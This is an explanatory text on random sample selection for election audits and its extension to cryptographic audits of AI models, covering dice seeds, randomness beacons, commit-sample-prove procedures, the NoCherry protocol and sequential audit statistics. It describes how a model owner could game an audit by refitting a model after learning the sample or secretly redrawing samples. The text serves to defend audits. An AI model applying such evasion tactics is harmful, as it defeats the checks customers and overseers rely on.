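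In the group's method, dice choose every precinct directly. *In Defense of Pseudorandom Sample Selection*, by Calandrino, Halderman and Felten, describes a simplified version. A county with 8,000 precincts needs four dice, one for each digit, and four officials roll them at the same time. If the dice show 7, 3, 2 and 3, the county audits precinct 7,323. If the number is too high or has already come up, the officials roll again.

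Joseph Hall, who later led the report on California's first risk-limiting audits, agreed with Cordero, objecting that software is easy to modify and very hard to verify, especially when a vendor owns it. In Capitol Weekly's *When Dungeons & Dragons meets California elections*, he said that a voter watching a computer make the selection sees only "someone hitting return" and a bunch of numbers. A California working group, whose report Stark co-wrote, went further in July 2007. According to Calandrino and colleagues, it proposed a legal ban on computer-based generators in audits, including cryptographic ones.

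Events in Alameda County early the next year complicated the case for physical methods. Officials there chose precincts by pulling numbered ping-pong balls out of a rotating hopper in front of observers, drawing the last three digits first. They stopped if those digits made a number from 205 to 999, because only one precinct matched. Lower numbers could match two precincts, such as 0150 and 1150, so the officials drew a 0 or a 1 to choose between them. Hall (2008), in *On Improving the Uniformity of Randomness with Alameda County’s Random Selection Process*, calculated that this method gave 409 of the 1,204 precincts, or 34%, half the chance of the others. The bias would have been much worse if officials had tried to fix it by starting with the thousands digit and redrawing any single digit that led to a number above 1204. The last five precincts would then have been about 67 times as likely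 to be chosen as those below 1000. The correct fix is to discard the whole number and redraw every digit.

Hall did not think the bias was a disaster. Tim Erickson had been able to notice it because the procedure was open to view. The officials followed the procedure in public every time, but even close observers could find the fault only by doing the arithmetic.

Calandrino and colleagues objected in 2008 that people can watch a roll of the dice and still be unable to verify that it was fair. An official could swap a loaded die in and out by sleight of hand or "accidentally" touch a die with glue. An observer who tests the dice afterward cannot know whether they have changed since the roll. If even one die never shows a number below five, no precinct whose digits are all below five will ever come up, and a cheat could safely alter results in every such precinct. Using dice alone is also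 slow. At one roll every five seconds, selecting 400 precincts takes more than half an hour, and they estimated that rolling a random number for each ballot in a New Jersey statewide race would take months.

In their alternative, several people, such as party officials, candidates and concerned citizens, each roll five ten-sided dice ten times in private. Each person seals the 50 digits in an envelope and puts it in a transparent locked box. Officials open the envelopes in public and type in the digits, and a computer hashes them into one seed for a cryptographic generator. Each participant contributes up to 166 bits of randomness. If one of them is honest and keeps the numbers secret until the box opens, nobody can predict the seed, even if all the others cheat together. Citizens don't need to trust the computer, because the digits and the algorithm are public and anyone can repeat the calculation.

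The two groups disagreed mainly about how much citizens should be able to understand. Cordero's group wanted most citizens to understand fully why the selection is fair, and dice come close to meeting that standard. Calandrino and colleagues thought it enough for people to understand the steps, since few people understand the statistics of an audit either, and would leave judging the algorithm to independent cryptographers. Cordero's group had also assumed that officials would be unwilling or unable to use generators properly. Calandrino and colleagues thought simple dice rolling was a reasonable option if a state banned generators.

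Another compromise was a generator simple enough for a pocket calculator. Rivest (2008), in *A “Sum of Square Roots” (SSR) Pseudorandom Sampling Method For Election Audits*, proposed one that takes a 15-digit seed from dice and gives each precinct a number between 0 and 1. For a 5% audit, officials would pick every precinct whose number is 0.05 or less. Boulder County (2008) used Rivest's generator that November. Five people each threw three dice in private and wrote down the digits, which made the seed 702758241994347. To get the number for batch 000149, anyone could split both figures into three parts, join the parts in pairs and add up the square roots:

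√0070275 + √0182419 + √4994347 = 265.094 + 427.105 + 2234.804 ≈ 2927.003.

The digits after the decimal point are the batch's random number, which is 0.003267 in the county's more exact calculation. Boulder explained that an observer who trusted only one of the five people would still know that the selection involved real randomness. But that person's three dice add only about 10 bits of randomness, far fewer than a sheet of 50 digits.

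In *On the Security of Election Audits with Low Entropy Randomness*, Rescorla (2009) asked how short a seed can safely be. He first considered printed tables of random digits, another way to avoid hours of dice rolling. An official picks a random starting point in a published table and reads forward. The attacker has the same table, so only the starting point is unknown, and the attacker can alter the precincts whose numbers appear least often. With 1,000 precincts, ten of them altered, and a table of 200,000 entries, an audit of 368 precincts should catch at least one altered precinct 99% of the time. If the attacker chose the precincts with the rarest numbers, officials would have to audit 540 for the same chance. Rescorla called the attacker's advantage modest and probably not enough to determine whether a fraud succeeds.

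Cryptographic generators did better than tables for seeds of the same length. Two nearby starting points in a table give almost the same sample, whereas two generator seeds give unrelated samples. Encryption needs very long keys because an attacker can try keys until a message makes sense. Trying audit seeds in this way doesn't help an attacker after the dice are rolled, and before the roll the attacker needs to predict the seed. Rescorla concluded that generators "appear safe with modest-sized seeds".

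Colorado's practice from 2017 combined the two approaches. People roll dice in public, as Cordero's group wanted, but only to produce a seed, from which a cryptographic generator computes the sample. Ottoboni and colleagues use the same method, with SHA-256 and 20 dice. Ottoboni's coauthors include Halderman, who had argued for generators in 2008, and Stark, whose working group had wanted to ban them.

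The states did not adopt the sealed envelopes. In Denver, each of 20 people rolls one digit of the seed, so an attacker who controlled 19 of the dice would leave only ten possible seeds. A conspiracy that large among volunteers seems unlikely, and ten honest dice already give ten billion possible seeds. Pennsylvania's arrangement is weaker against collusion because all the rollers work for the same department.

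### Seeds for an audit across borders

Rolling dice at a public meeting suits a county whose observers live nearby. In an audit of an AI model, the model owner, the auditor and the customers may be in different countries, and people who watch the roll on video have to trust that the dice are fair and the video is live.

The Internet Engineering Task Force, the volunteer body that writes many of the internet's technical standards, faces a similar problem when it chooses the voting members of its nominating committee at random from volunteers around the world. RFC 3797 (2004), by Donald Eastlake, describes how to do this so that anyone can check the result. The organiser publishes a numbered list of volunteers, the algorithm and the sources of randomness, such as the winning numbers of named lotteries on set future dates. After the draws, anyone can write the numbers in the prescribed format,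 hash them with a counter and divide the hash by the number of volunteers. The remainder identifies the first member. That person leaves the list, and the next hash picks from those who remain.

Eastlake warned against using share prices and trading volumes as sources of randomness, because suspensions, mergers and stock splits can cause disputes over the correct figure. He also advised that the last event should supply much of the randomness by itself. If it adds only a little, someone with slight influence over it can wait for the earlier results, work out which committee each possible outcome would select, and push for a favourable one.

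RFC 3797 also calls for enough randomness to make every possible committee reachable, which takes about 44 bits for a committee of 10 from 100 volunteers. By the same standard, 20 dice would be far too few for an audit. There are about 6 × 10¹³⁹ ways to choose 100 claims out of 1,000, which would take 464 bits to cover, and 20 dice can produce at most 10²⁰ of them. On Rescorla's reasoning, this does little harm in an audit, because a cheat who cannot predict which of the 10²⁰ samples will be drawn gains nothing from knowing that the rest are impossible.

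With a randomness beacon, the parties do not have to search for suitable events. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs one, which Rivest helped to motivate by suggesting that public randomness would be useful for auditing voting machines. NIST's *Interoperable Randomness Beacons* describes a beacon that combines at least two separate generators to issue a fresh 512-bit string, called a pulse, about once a minute. Each pulse carries a number, a time stamp and a digital signature, which is a code that only the holder of a secret key can make but anyone can check. Each pulse also includes a hash that links it to earlier ones, so NIST could not replace an old value unnoticed.

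The signature proves that a value came from NIST, but a dishonest operator there could still generate many values in secret and publish the most convenient one. The League of Entropy, a group of companies, universities and other organisations, runs a beacon called drand that does not rely on a single operator. Each member holds a share of one signing key, and more than half of the members must cooperate to sign the number of the current round. The hash of their joint signature is the random value. Only one valid signature exists for each round, so the members cannot choose between values. If more than half of them conspired, they could compute every future value in advance, but a smaller group could not.

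| | Public dice | NIST beacon | drand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be honest | Enough of the people who roll and supply the dice | NIST | About half of the member organisations |
| Who can watch | People in the room, and others by video | Nobody outside NIST, but anyone can check the signature | Nobody outside the members, but anyone can check the signature |
| How a published statement names the seed in advance | Place and time of the meeting | Time stamp of a future pulse | Number of a future round |
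| What happens after a failure | Officials call people back and roll again | The auditor follows a fallback rule | The auditor follows a fallback rule |

Cordero's complaint applies even more strongly to beacons, because an ordinary person can see less of a beacon than of an official pressing a key. The complaint probably matters less in a model audit than in an election, because people who read a model audit already have to trust cryptographers that a zero-knowledge proof is sound. They may object more to who runs the beacon. A company outside the United States may not want to rely on an American government agency, particularly if that government has an interest in the audit.

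The parties can hash several sources together instead of agreeing on one. Rivest suggests joining the digits from the dice to digits from the NIST beacon. The combined seed is unpredictable if at least one source is, provided that no operator can choose a value after seeing the others. Calandrino and colleagues used sealed envelopes to prevent that. NIST's design publishes a commitment to part of each pulse's randomness ahead of time, so that the beacon's operator cannot adapt it to another beacon's latest output. The insurer and the auditor can also add their own secret numbers, with each publishing a commitment to a number and opening it only after both commitments have appeared.

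The insurer from the earlier sections, which has published codes for 1,000 claims, could add a rule for computing the seed to its statement. The seed would be the hash of two values, the first NIST pulse stamped noon or later on a certain day and the drand round due at the same time. The insurer should also include the hash of its own statement as an input, so that another company using the same pulse and round would get an unrelated sample.

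The statement also needs a rule for failures. Without one, if the beacon goes offline when its pulse is due, the parties would have to negotiate a replacement after some of the randomness was already known. A rule to wait for the next pulse would let a dishonest operator withhold a pulse it dislikes, blame a fault and try again. If a missing pulse instead sends the audit to a different service, the operator can withhold one pulse but then has no further influence on the seed.

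## Fixing the model before the draw and allowing only one draw

An unpredictable seed protects an audit only if nobody can change the things under audit once the seed appears. Colorado's audit schedule follows this order. Under the Colorado Secretary of State's *Rule 25. Post-election audit* (2023), each county finishes its count on the tenth day after the election. By 5 p.m. that day, it must send the state its ballot manifest and its file of cast-vote records, each with a hash. The state rolls the dice on the thirteenth day, and before midnight it must publish the list of ballots to fetch. After the election of 4 November 2025, the counties' deadline fell on a Friday, and the Colorado Secretary of State scheduled the dice meeting for 10 a.m. the next Monday.

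Before hashing the records, a county checks that it has one record for every ballot sheet in the manifest and that the votes in the records add up to the reported totals. It also keeps the paper in sealed containers, in the order in which the scanners read it. Suppose the seed selects the 312th ballot in container 2. An official who could still reorder the container could put a ballot there that matches the record, and one who could still edit the file could change the record to match the ballot. Either way, the audit would find no discrepancy, even if other records were wrong. The seals guard against reordering, and the hashes at the state office would reveal an edit.

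The rule requires counties to send the hashes to the state but does not require the state to publish them before the roll. Voters therefore have to trust that the state received the files on time and accepted no replacements. Georgia required less trust in December 2022, when it published the hash of its manifests before its hand count began.

Late ballots make it harder to fix the set of ballots before the draw. Colorado leaves most of them out. A county may include provisional ballots, which officials count only after checking that the voter was eligible, but only those it accepted by the ninth day. Bernoulli sampling in polling places has no such cut-off, because workers select ballots wherever and whenever they stack them. Somebody could learn a statewide seed before the order of some stacks is fixed, so Ottoboni and colleagues suggest local seeds. At a sampling rate of 1%, a cheat who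 knew the seed early would have to place only about ten ballots in a stack of 1,000 to control the local sample. This would be hard to detect later, because ballots seldom stay in the same order once staff pool them or scan them centrally.

### Why the model has to be fixed too

Scanners finish reading the ballots before anyone rolls the dice to draw the sample, and one hash fixes every cast-vote record in the file. In a model audit, the owner has yet to run the model on the drawn items and can still change it. If the insurer learns on Monday which 100 claims are in the sample, it can adjust its model on Tuesday and give a valid proof on Wednesday. Luck and colleagues reported in July 2026 that a model prepared with knowledge of the audit set can pass the audit and still do badly on fresh data.

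They also examined nine published schemes for certifying hidden models and judged six of them at least partly vulnerable. For most schemes, the judgment depended on whether the owner must commit to the model before seeing the audit set. Several papers did not specify when the owner sees the set, and others proposed public datasets, which an owner may have had for years.

### Commit, sample, prove

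The remedy Luck and colleagues propose is mainly to put the steps in the right order. Let M be the model and D the population of cases it will be used on, each with its correct answer.

1. **Commit.** The owner sends the auditor com = Commit(M; r), a commitment to the model made with a fresh random string r.
2. **Sample.** The auditor draws n items independently from D and sends them to the owner.
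3. **Prove.** The owner gives a zero-knowledge proof that the model behind com passes an agreed test on these n items, and the auditor accepts or rejects.

The auditor tests only n items but wants to know how often the model errs across the whole population. Let e(M) be the population error rate and ê(M) the error rate in the sample. If the owner claims an error rate of at most t, the auditor picks a margin δ to allow for chance in the draw. The table shows the three thresholds for an insurer that claims an error rate of at most 10%, with a margin of two percentage points.

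| | Condition | Insurer's case |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner claims | e(M) ≤ t | At most 10% of all cases wrong |
| What the model must do to pass | ê(M) ≤ t + δ | At most 12% of sampled cases wrong |
| What a pass establishes | e(M) ≤ t + 2δ | At most 14% of all cases wrong |

The theorem needs a test that rarely gives the wrong answer in either direction. For every possible model,

Pr(the model fails the test, given that e(M) ≤ t) ≤ p₁,

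Pr(the model passes the test, given that e(M) > t + 2δ) ≤ p₂.

If these conditions hold, and the commitment and the proof system are secure, the procedure is complete and sound. Completeness means that an honest owner whose claim is true passes, except with probability p₁. Soundness means that an owner whose model is worse than the third threshold fails, however they built the model, except with probability p₂ plus the tiny chance that somebody breaks the cryptography. For error rates, both p₁ and p₂ are at most 2e^(−2nδ²), which is below 0.001 with 10,000 items and a margin of two points.

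The insurer's model therefore passes almost certainly if it errs on at most 10% of cases, and fails almost certainly if it errs on more than 14%. At error rates in between, it may pass or fail. A customer who hears that the model passed can rely on an error rate of at most 14%, but not on the 10% that the insurer claimed.

Soundness corresponds to the risk limit in an election audit, since both cap the chance that a wrong claim passes. Completeness has no close counterpart in election audits, because an unlucky sample of ballots only leads to more counting. In the model audit, an unlucky sample of claims would make an honest insurer fail, so the auditor must also keep the chance of such a sample small.

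The cryptography also prevents the owner from replacing the model after step 1 and keeps the model hidden from the auditor.

The soundness argument requires the owner to commit to the model before the auditor draws the items. If the commitment fits only one model, that model was fixed before the draw, so the items are independent of it and ordinary sampling theory applies. With most practical commitments, a second matching model can exist but is infeasible to find, which complicates the argument. Luck and colleagues handle this with a thought experiment in which they extract the model from a successful proof, rewind to just after the commitment, and test that model on fresh samples. An owner who often passes with a bad commitment must be using different models for different samples. That owner has found two models that fit one commitment, which the commitment scheme is supposed to make infeasible.

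The theorem assumes that the auditor draws the items fairly. An auditor colluding with the owner could reveal the items before the owner commits to a model, and outsiders would see the same valid proof. A public seed produced after the commitment prevents this, because the auditor cannot know the items in advance.

A public seed does not make the items independent of the model. If the list is the insurer's own archive of 1,000 claims, the insurer knows every answer before it commits. It could fit the model to the entire archive, and the model would then do well on any 100 claims, however fairly they were drawn. The insurer needs a list that it has not seen when it commits. Another party could hold the claims and publish only their salted codes. Or the insurer could commit to the model on 1 March, and the auditor could draw from claims that arrive during March, once an independent expert has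 decided them.

The owner also learns the sampled items in step 2 and could prepare its next model for them. Luck and colleagues conclude that a secure system of audits probably needs a steady supply of fresh data. Their procedure doesn't carry over well to certificates about training, such as a proof that a developer added enough random noise to protect the people in the training data, because the owner supplies the data on which those certificates depend.

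### Drawing again until the sample looks good

Drawing numbered balls from a tumbler gives a few results an hour, but a computer can draw thousands of samples in minutes, and its owner can show one and delete the rest. Karamuk and colleagues trace the problem to *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), a law review article by Joshua Kroll, Edward Felten and five colleagues. Kroll's group described how an operator could draw random values repeatedly and keep the preferred result. To oversee automated decisions, they proposed combining commitments with fair random choices and taking the seed from a beacon. Felten had already defended seeded generators for election audits in 2008.

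Nobody can tell from the remaining sample whether others were discarded, because an honest draw could have produced it. Suppose the insurer's model decides 700 of the 1,000 claims correctly, and a customer wants to see at least 80 right out of 100. An honest draw gives such a result about 1.3% of the time. If the insurer can make 100 secret draws, it has roughly a 70% chance of getting at least one sample that meets the customer's requirement.

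A beacon alone does not stop a company from choosing among samples, because the seed also depends on the company's own statement. The company can write 100 versions of the statement by reordering the claims, choosing new salts or adding a dummy claim, and each version will get a different sample from the same beacon value. It can then publish the version with the most favorable sample and never mention the others.

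Karamuk and colleagues calculate what repeated drawing does to an audit of the list itself, where a bad item is one that is fabricated, flawed or impossible to produce. If one draw catches at least one bad item with probability P, a cheat who makes g hidden draws finds at least one clean sample with probability

1 − Pᵍ.

The table applies this to an auditor who draws 100 items from a list of 1,000. Karamuk and colleagues give the results for five draws with 10 and 50 bad items, and the other repeated-draw figures follow from the same formula.

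| Bad items | One draw catches at least one | Cheat escapes with one draw | Cheat escapes with five draws | Cheat escapes with 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 90% | over 99.9% | practically certain |
| 10 | 65% | 35% | 88% | practically certain |
| 50 | 99.6% | 0.45% | 2.2% | about 99% |

Fifty bad items would almost never go undetected in a single honest draw, but a cheater who secretly makes 1,000 draws can almost always hide them. At the speed Karamuk and colleagues measured, a laptop could make 1,000 draws in a few seconds.

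The soundness guarantee for models weakens in the same way because it covers only one commitment. With 10,000 items and a margin of two points, a bad model has at most a 0.067% chance of passing. An owner who could secretly run 1,000 separate audits of bad models might have up to a 49% chance of at least one passing.

### The NoCherry protocol

NoCherry, a protocol by Karamuk and colleagues, addresses both late commitments and repeated drawing. It uses the drand beacon, which publishes a new value every three seconds, and several independently operated servers. The insurer's committed list would go through the following steps.

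The insurer signs a single statement containing the item codes in order, the number of items, the sampling rate, the selection method, a name for the audit and the number of the current beacon round, which Karamuk and colleagues call the anchor round. The hash of the signed statement identifies the commitment on every server.

The insurer then sends the statement to all the servers at once. Each server records the arrival time on its own clock and checks the signature. It accepts the statement only if the beacon value that will choose the sample is at least a second away. That value always comes from the second round after the anchor.

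| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | Round 500 appears |
| 12:00:01 | The insurer signs its statement, naming round 500 |
| Before 12:00:05 | Servers accept the statement |
| 12:00:06 | Round 502 appears and determines the sample |

A server that receives the statement at 12:00:05 or later must reject it. It must not switch to round 503, because the same list could then get different samples on different servers. Each server also rejects a statement whose anchor round is more than a second in the future.

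When round 502 appears, every server computes the same sample from the beacon value and the commitment hash. In batch mode, the computer shuffles the list and takes a fixed number of items. In per-item mode, it gives each item its own pseudorandom number and selects the item if that number falls below a threshold, as in Bernoulli sampling. Per-item mode suits a holder who registers items one at a time. If the selection probability is p and the list has k bad items, all of them escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the audit catches at least one with probability

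1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

For the list of 1,000 items in the table, per-item mode with a 10% rate gives almost the same chances as batch mode, and its formula doesn't depend on the length of the list. The two modes differ noticeably when bad items make up a large share of a short list. With 50 bad items out of 100 and a 1% rate, batch mode always draws one item and catches a bad one 50% of the time, while per-item mode sometimes draws nothing and catches a bad one only 39.5% of the time.

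Each server returns a signed receipt with the statement, its arrival time, the beacon value and the selected items. The insurer then releases the selected claims with their salts. Anyone who has the receipts and the released claims can check the signatures, confirm that the recorded arrival time was before round 502, recompute the sample and match each claim to its code. These checks don't require a server, so they still work if the servers have shut down. For a list of 100,000 items, checking a receipt took 119 milliseconds in batch mode and 239 in per-item mode.

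A dishonest server could help the insurer backdate a commitment by issuing a receipt that looks valid but records a false arrival time. The person relying on the audit therefore names the required servers in advance and demands a receipt from each, so the insurer would have to corrupt all of them. In Colorado, by contrast, only the state office receives the counties' hashes.

### Allowing one commitment per name

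The anchor round does not prevent repeated drawing, since the insurer could send 100 versions of its list within the same four seconds. NoCherry limits this by having each server accept only one commitment under each name. A name consists of the holder's public key, the name of a series of audits and a number in that series. Before the audit, the insurer and its customer agree on the servers and on a name, such as "claims audit, number 1" under the insurer's key.

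If the insurer now sends version A to one honest server and version B to another, it cannot get receipts from both for either version. Even if only one of the required servers is honest and the others collude with the insurer, that server signs for only one version.

The insurer could also abandon an unfavorable draw, because it learns its sample as soon as round 502 appears, before the customer has seen any receipt. It could claim that a server had failed and ask to restart the audit under a new name. To prevent this, the customer asks every required server which commitment it holds under the old name. If any server holds one that the insurer signed, the audit must use that commitment, and the insurer fails without a full set of receipts and released items. The customer may accept a new name only if every server answers and none lists the old name.

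Under this rule, an honest holder can fail the audit because of a fault at one server. Karamuk and colleagues suggest that a later selection round would reduce such failures by allowing more time for delivery.

Their timing experiments give some idea of how often deliveries fail. They ran three servers locally with the live drand beacon and staggered the arrivals by up to three seconds. Servers that used the next round after each arrival disagreed in 211 of 420 trials, and their samples differed in 208 of those. With the anchor rule, all 807 accepted submissions used the prescribed round. Many of the rejections were intended, because the experimenters deliberately delayed two-thirds of the 1,890 submissions in these trials.

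Submissions without that extra delay did better, but their success depended on how the sender found the current round. Senders who asked a public relay for the latest round often got an old number, and the servers accepted only 70% of their submissions. All three servers accepted in 39 of 70 trials. When senders also worked out the round from their own clocks, the servers accepted 97%, and all three accepted in 126 of 140 trials. Receipts took a median of 4.2 seconds to arrive with this method. One trial in ten still did not complete, so a false claim of a server fault would be believable. The experiments support the claim that servers following the anchor rule agree. They provide little evidence about failure rates on the open internet, since a local test has neither long-distance delays nor independent clocks.

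### What the protocol leaves to others

Karamuk and colleagues leave identity checks to whoever runs the audit. Signing keys are free, so an insurer could make 100 keys and register one version of its list under each. The name rule does not protect a customer who accepts any key. They plan to use their method in a video benchmark that several institutions will run together, each joining by invitation under one accountable identity. The institutions will commit to the model's responses as well as the test cases, much as Colorado counties fix their cast-vote records as well as their manifests. They have not yet reported results from this deployment.

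A single fair draw is also weak against a few bad items, and penalties have to make up the difference. If a cheat gains G when one bad item escapes and loses R when the audit catches it, cheating does not pay on average if

p ≥ G / (G + R),

where p is the chance of being caught. At a 10% sampling rate, R must be at least nine times G, so an insurer that could gain 10,000 dollars would need to face a loss of 90,000. At 5%, the penalty has to be 19 times the gain. With five hidden draws at the 10% rate, the chance of being caught falls to 0.1⁵, and the required penalty is 99,999 times the gain, or nearly a billion dollars for the same insurer. The calculation treats the cheat as indifferent to risk, which real companies may not be.

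Even honest audits reveal more of a private list each time they are repeated. At a 10% sampling rate, ten independent audits would expose about 65% of the items on average.

The protocol guarantees nothing about items that the holder left off the list, and it cannot make a holder release the selected ones. Karamuk and colleagues sketch their security arguments without giving full proofs, and say that the current version has not yet been used in production. They list a public log of all registrations as future work. Such a log would let outsiders notice if a server omitted entries, which checking a single receipt cannot reveal.

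NoCherry was designed for items, but its signed statement has a free-form field where a model owner could put the code that commits to the model. The same receipts would then show that both the list and the model were in place before the draw.

### Audit sets that many auditors can reuse

In the commit-sample-prove procedure, a second auditor who does not trust the first must start over with a new sample. Couteau and colleagues describe conditions under which any number of auditors can share one audit set, generated from a lottery or beacon value. The owner runs the model on all the items once, and each auditor then checks a small part of the work.

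The amount of work depends on g, the gap between an error the auditor will tolerate in a claim and one the audit has to catch. Suppose the insurer claims 90% accuracy, and the auditor will accept a claim that is one percentage point off but wants to catch one that is three points off. Then g is 0.02. The owner evaluates a number of items proportional to 1/g², which is 2,500, and each auditor evaluates a number proportional to 1/g, which is 50. The actual counts are these figures multiplied by constants that depend on how sure the auditor wants to be.

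A simple version of the protocol shows why so few checks are enough. The owner reports whether the model got each item right. The auditor confirms that the average of these reports matches the claim, then re-evaluates a random sample of the items. If the reported average is two percentage points too high, at least 2% of the reports are false, and the chance that 150 random checks miss them all is at most 0.98¹⁵⁰, or about 5%. The auditor must choose the sample after the owner has reported, or the owner could report truthfully on only those items. Couteau and colleagues' main protocol also needs few checks, and it greatly reduces the amount of data the owner sends.

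The audit set can be reused only if the owner fixes the model before the public value appears and leaves it unchanged afterward. Couteau and colleagues' framework does not cover an owner who can change the model after learning the audit set. Anyone can generate the whole set once the seed is public, so a new version of the model needs a new seed. This requirement is consistent with Luck and colleagues' warning about reused test data. Many auditors may check one fixed model on the same items, but the owner must not be able to use those items to prepare the next model.

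The program that generates the items and the criteria for judging the model also have to be fixed before the seed. Otherwise the owner could generate the set, try 100 criteria and announce the most flattering one, which is repeated drawing in another form. The owner can still make several claims if it names them all beforehand. For k criteria and an overall error probability of β, the owner's work grows in proportion to

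ln(k/β) / g².

If β is 1%, going from one criterion to 100 only doubles the number of items. Comparing approval rates for two groups involves four such averages.

Reuse also depends on generated data. For cases from a real population, each auditor has to collect a number of fresh samples proportional to 1/g², and Couteau and colleagues prove that interacting with the owner cannot, in general, reduce that number. Auditors could share real data if they trusted one auditor to gather and publish it, but Couteau and colleagues consider that a much stronger and less reasonable assumption than trust in a beacon.

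Their framework assumes that the model came before the seed, but it includes no record that would prove this to someone who checks later. An owner could quietly fix ten models for ten beacon values and publish the most favorable pair. Karamuk and colleagues point out that the framework does not attest when anyone registered a commitment, and that Couteau and colleagues report no implementation. NoCherry's receipts could supply the missing record. The owner would register the commitment to the model, the hash of the generating program and the list of criteria under one agreed name, and the round that NoCherry prescribes would provide the seed. Neither group has tested this combination.

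## When an election audit may stop

After workers read the drawn ballots, the auditors decide whether they have seen enough to stop. They start by assuming that the reported winner did not win (the null hypothesis), and they stop only when the sample would be very improbable under that assumption.

Auditors have to rule out every way the reported winner could have lost. An exact tie is the hardest to rule out, because a random sample from a tied contest favours the reported winner fairly often. A sample would seldom do so if the other candidate had won by a landslide. The calculations therefore use a tie as the worst case.

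### Looking at the sample more than once

An ordinary significance test is valid only for one look at a sample whose size was fixed beforehand. Suppose the machines report that candidate A beat candidate B, but the two are tied. The auditors will stop as soon as A's lead in the sample is so large that a tie would produce it at most 5% of the time. After five ballots, all five must be for A, which happens in 3.1% of tied contests. After eight ballots, at least seven must be for A, which happens in 3.5%. Auditors who check at both points have a 5.1% chance of wrongly stopping at one of them. If they check after every one of the first 20 ballots, the chance is 9.9%, and it climbs towards 100% as they continue.

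Auditors must check the evidence repeatedly because they cannot know in advance how many ballots they will need. Abraham Wald's 1945 sequential test allows this. For each ballot drawn, the auditors divide the probability of drawing it if the reported result is right by the probability of drawing it if the contest is tied, and they multiply these ratios together as they go.

The product behaves like the money of a gambler who starts with one dollar and bets on each ballot at odds that are fair in a tied contest. In a fair game, the gambler's average holding stays at one dollar under any betting strategy, including one that stops on reaching 20 dollars. The chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is therefore at most 1 in 20. A 6% chance, for example, would raise the average to at least 1.20 dollars. This bound, called Ville's inequality after the mathematician Jean Ville, holds however often anyone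 checks the gambler's money. If A actually lost, the bets are worse than fair and the chance is smaller still.

The auditors stop when the product reaches 1/α, where α is the risk limit, so for a risk limit of 5% they stop at 20. The risk limit holds for any number of rounds of sampling, as Ottoboni and colleagues show for their polling-place method.

### BRAVO

BRAVO, which Lindeman and colleagues published in 2012, applies Wald's test to audits that only tally the votes in the sample, known as ballot-polling audits. Suppose the machines report that A won by 55% to 45%, and the risk limit is 5%. In a tied contest, half the ballots are for each candidate, so the two ratios are

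0.55 / 0.50 = 1.1 for a ballot for A, and 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.9 for a ballot for B.

The auditors start at 1, multiply by 1.1 for each ballot for A and by 0.9 for each ballot for B, and stop when the product reaches 20. After ballots for A, A, B and A, the product is 1.1 × 1.1 × 0.9 × 1.1 ≈ 1.20. Anyone in the room can follow this with a pocket calculator. In a tied contest the two factors average 1, so on average the product stays at 1.

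A sample with 330 ballots for A and 270 for B gives 1.1³³⁰ × 0.9²⁷⁰ ≈ 20.2, just enough to stop. Real samples do not split so neatly, and the average number of ballots, if the reported result is right, is about

(ln 20 + ½ ln 1.1) / (0.55 ln 1.1 + 0.45 ln 0.9) = 3.0434 / 0.005008 ≈ 608.

The denominator is the average amount each ballot adds to the product's logarithm. The term ½ ln 1.1 is included because the last ballot usually takes the product a little past 20. If there are other candidates, the auditors keep a separate product for A against each of them, and for each product they skip ballots that favour neither of the two candidates.

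BRAVO is efficient only when the reported share is roughly right. Suppose A really won, but with 52% instead of 55%. Each ballot for A still multiplies the product by 1.1, but there are now too few of them, so the product tends to shrink. In a large contest, nearly half of such audits would never reach 20 and would end in a full hand count that confirms A. The risk limit still holds, but the audit takes more work.

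### Comparing ballots with machine records

A sampled ballot can provide much more information when the voting system stores a cast-vote record for each ballot, because auditors can compare the two. Suppose A is reported to have beaten B by 10 percentage points but actually lost. Recording a vote for B as a vote for A shifts the margin by two votes, the most a single error can, so at least 5% of the records must be wrong. The chance that the next sampled record matches its ballot is then at most 95%, and a long run of matches is unlikely.

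The Kaplan-Markov formula makes this precise. An overstatement is an error that made A's lead look bigger than it was, by one vote if, say, the paper shows no choice where the record shows A, or by two if the paper shows B. An understatement made the lead look smaller. After n ballots with o₁ one-vote and o₂ two-vote overstatements, the auditors compute

P = (1 − m/2γ)ⁿ / [(1 − 1/2γ)^o₁ × (1 − 1/γ)^o₂]

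and stop when P is no larger than the risk limit. Here m is the margin and γ is an inflation factor slightly above 1, usually 1.03905. Understatements add similar terms that lower P. The inverse, 1/P, is a gambler's holding like BRAVO's product, so the auditors may check it as often as they like.

For a 10% margin, m/2γ = 0.1 / 2.0781 = 0.04812. Each matching ballot multiplies P by 0.95188. Without discrepancies, the number of ballots needed is

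ln 20 / −ln 0.95188 = 2.9957 / 0.049317 = 60.7,

so the audit stops at 61. One one-vote overstatement divides P by 0.51879, which adds 0.6563 to the numerator. The result is 74.05, so the audit needs 75 ballots. One two-vote overstatement divides P by 0.0376 and raises the number to 128.

If γ were exactly 1, the term 1 − 1/γ would be zero, and a single two-vote error would force a full hand count no matter how many later ballots matched. Setting γ to 1.03905 prevents this, but when there are no errors the audit must check two more ballots than the 59 it would need with γ = 1.

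The table gives sample sizes at a 5% risk limit, calculated with the same formulas.

| Margin | BRAVO, average if the report is right | Comparison, no discrepancy | Comparison, one one-vote overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 153 | 30 | 37 |
| 10% | 608 | 61 | 75 |
| 5% | 2,415 | 124 | 150 |
| 2% | about 15,000 | 310 | 378 |
| 1% | about 60,000 | 622 | 758 |

Halving the margin roughly doubles the sample a comparison audit needs and quadruples the sample a polling audit needs. *Adaptive Risk-Limiting Comparison Audits* (Fuller, Harrison and Russell, 2024) states this as a general rule and gives larger comparison samples, 110 ballots at a 10% margin and 548 at 2%. Both figures agree with Kaplan-Markov if γ is 1.1 and the sample contains one discrepancy of each of the four kinds (one-vote and two-vote, over and under). At a 10% margin, planners who expect a few discrepancies will want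 a sample closer to 110 ballots than 61.

Neither method is practical in very close contests, and Georgia chose to count every presidential ballot in 2020. At comfortable margins, ballot polling can still take less work than comparison, which needs a record for each ballot. Fuller and colleagues know of no mass-produced polling-place scanner that makes records traceable to individual ballots, so officials would have to scan ballots cast there a second time. In Rhode Island's pilot, this setup was estimated to take about six times as long as the audit itself at a 10% margin. The state used ballot polling for its 2020 presidential audit, presumably for that reason.

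They themselves propose making records only for the batches the draw selects. The auditors pick a batch, have it scanned, check that the new records add up to the batch's reported total, and then compare one ballot with its record. At a 1% margin and a 5% risk limit, Florida would have to make records for 22% of its ballots. Connecticut, which is smaller, would need them for 78%, so the method reduces the work there only modestly in close contests.

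### SHANGRLA and ALPHA

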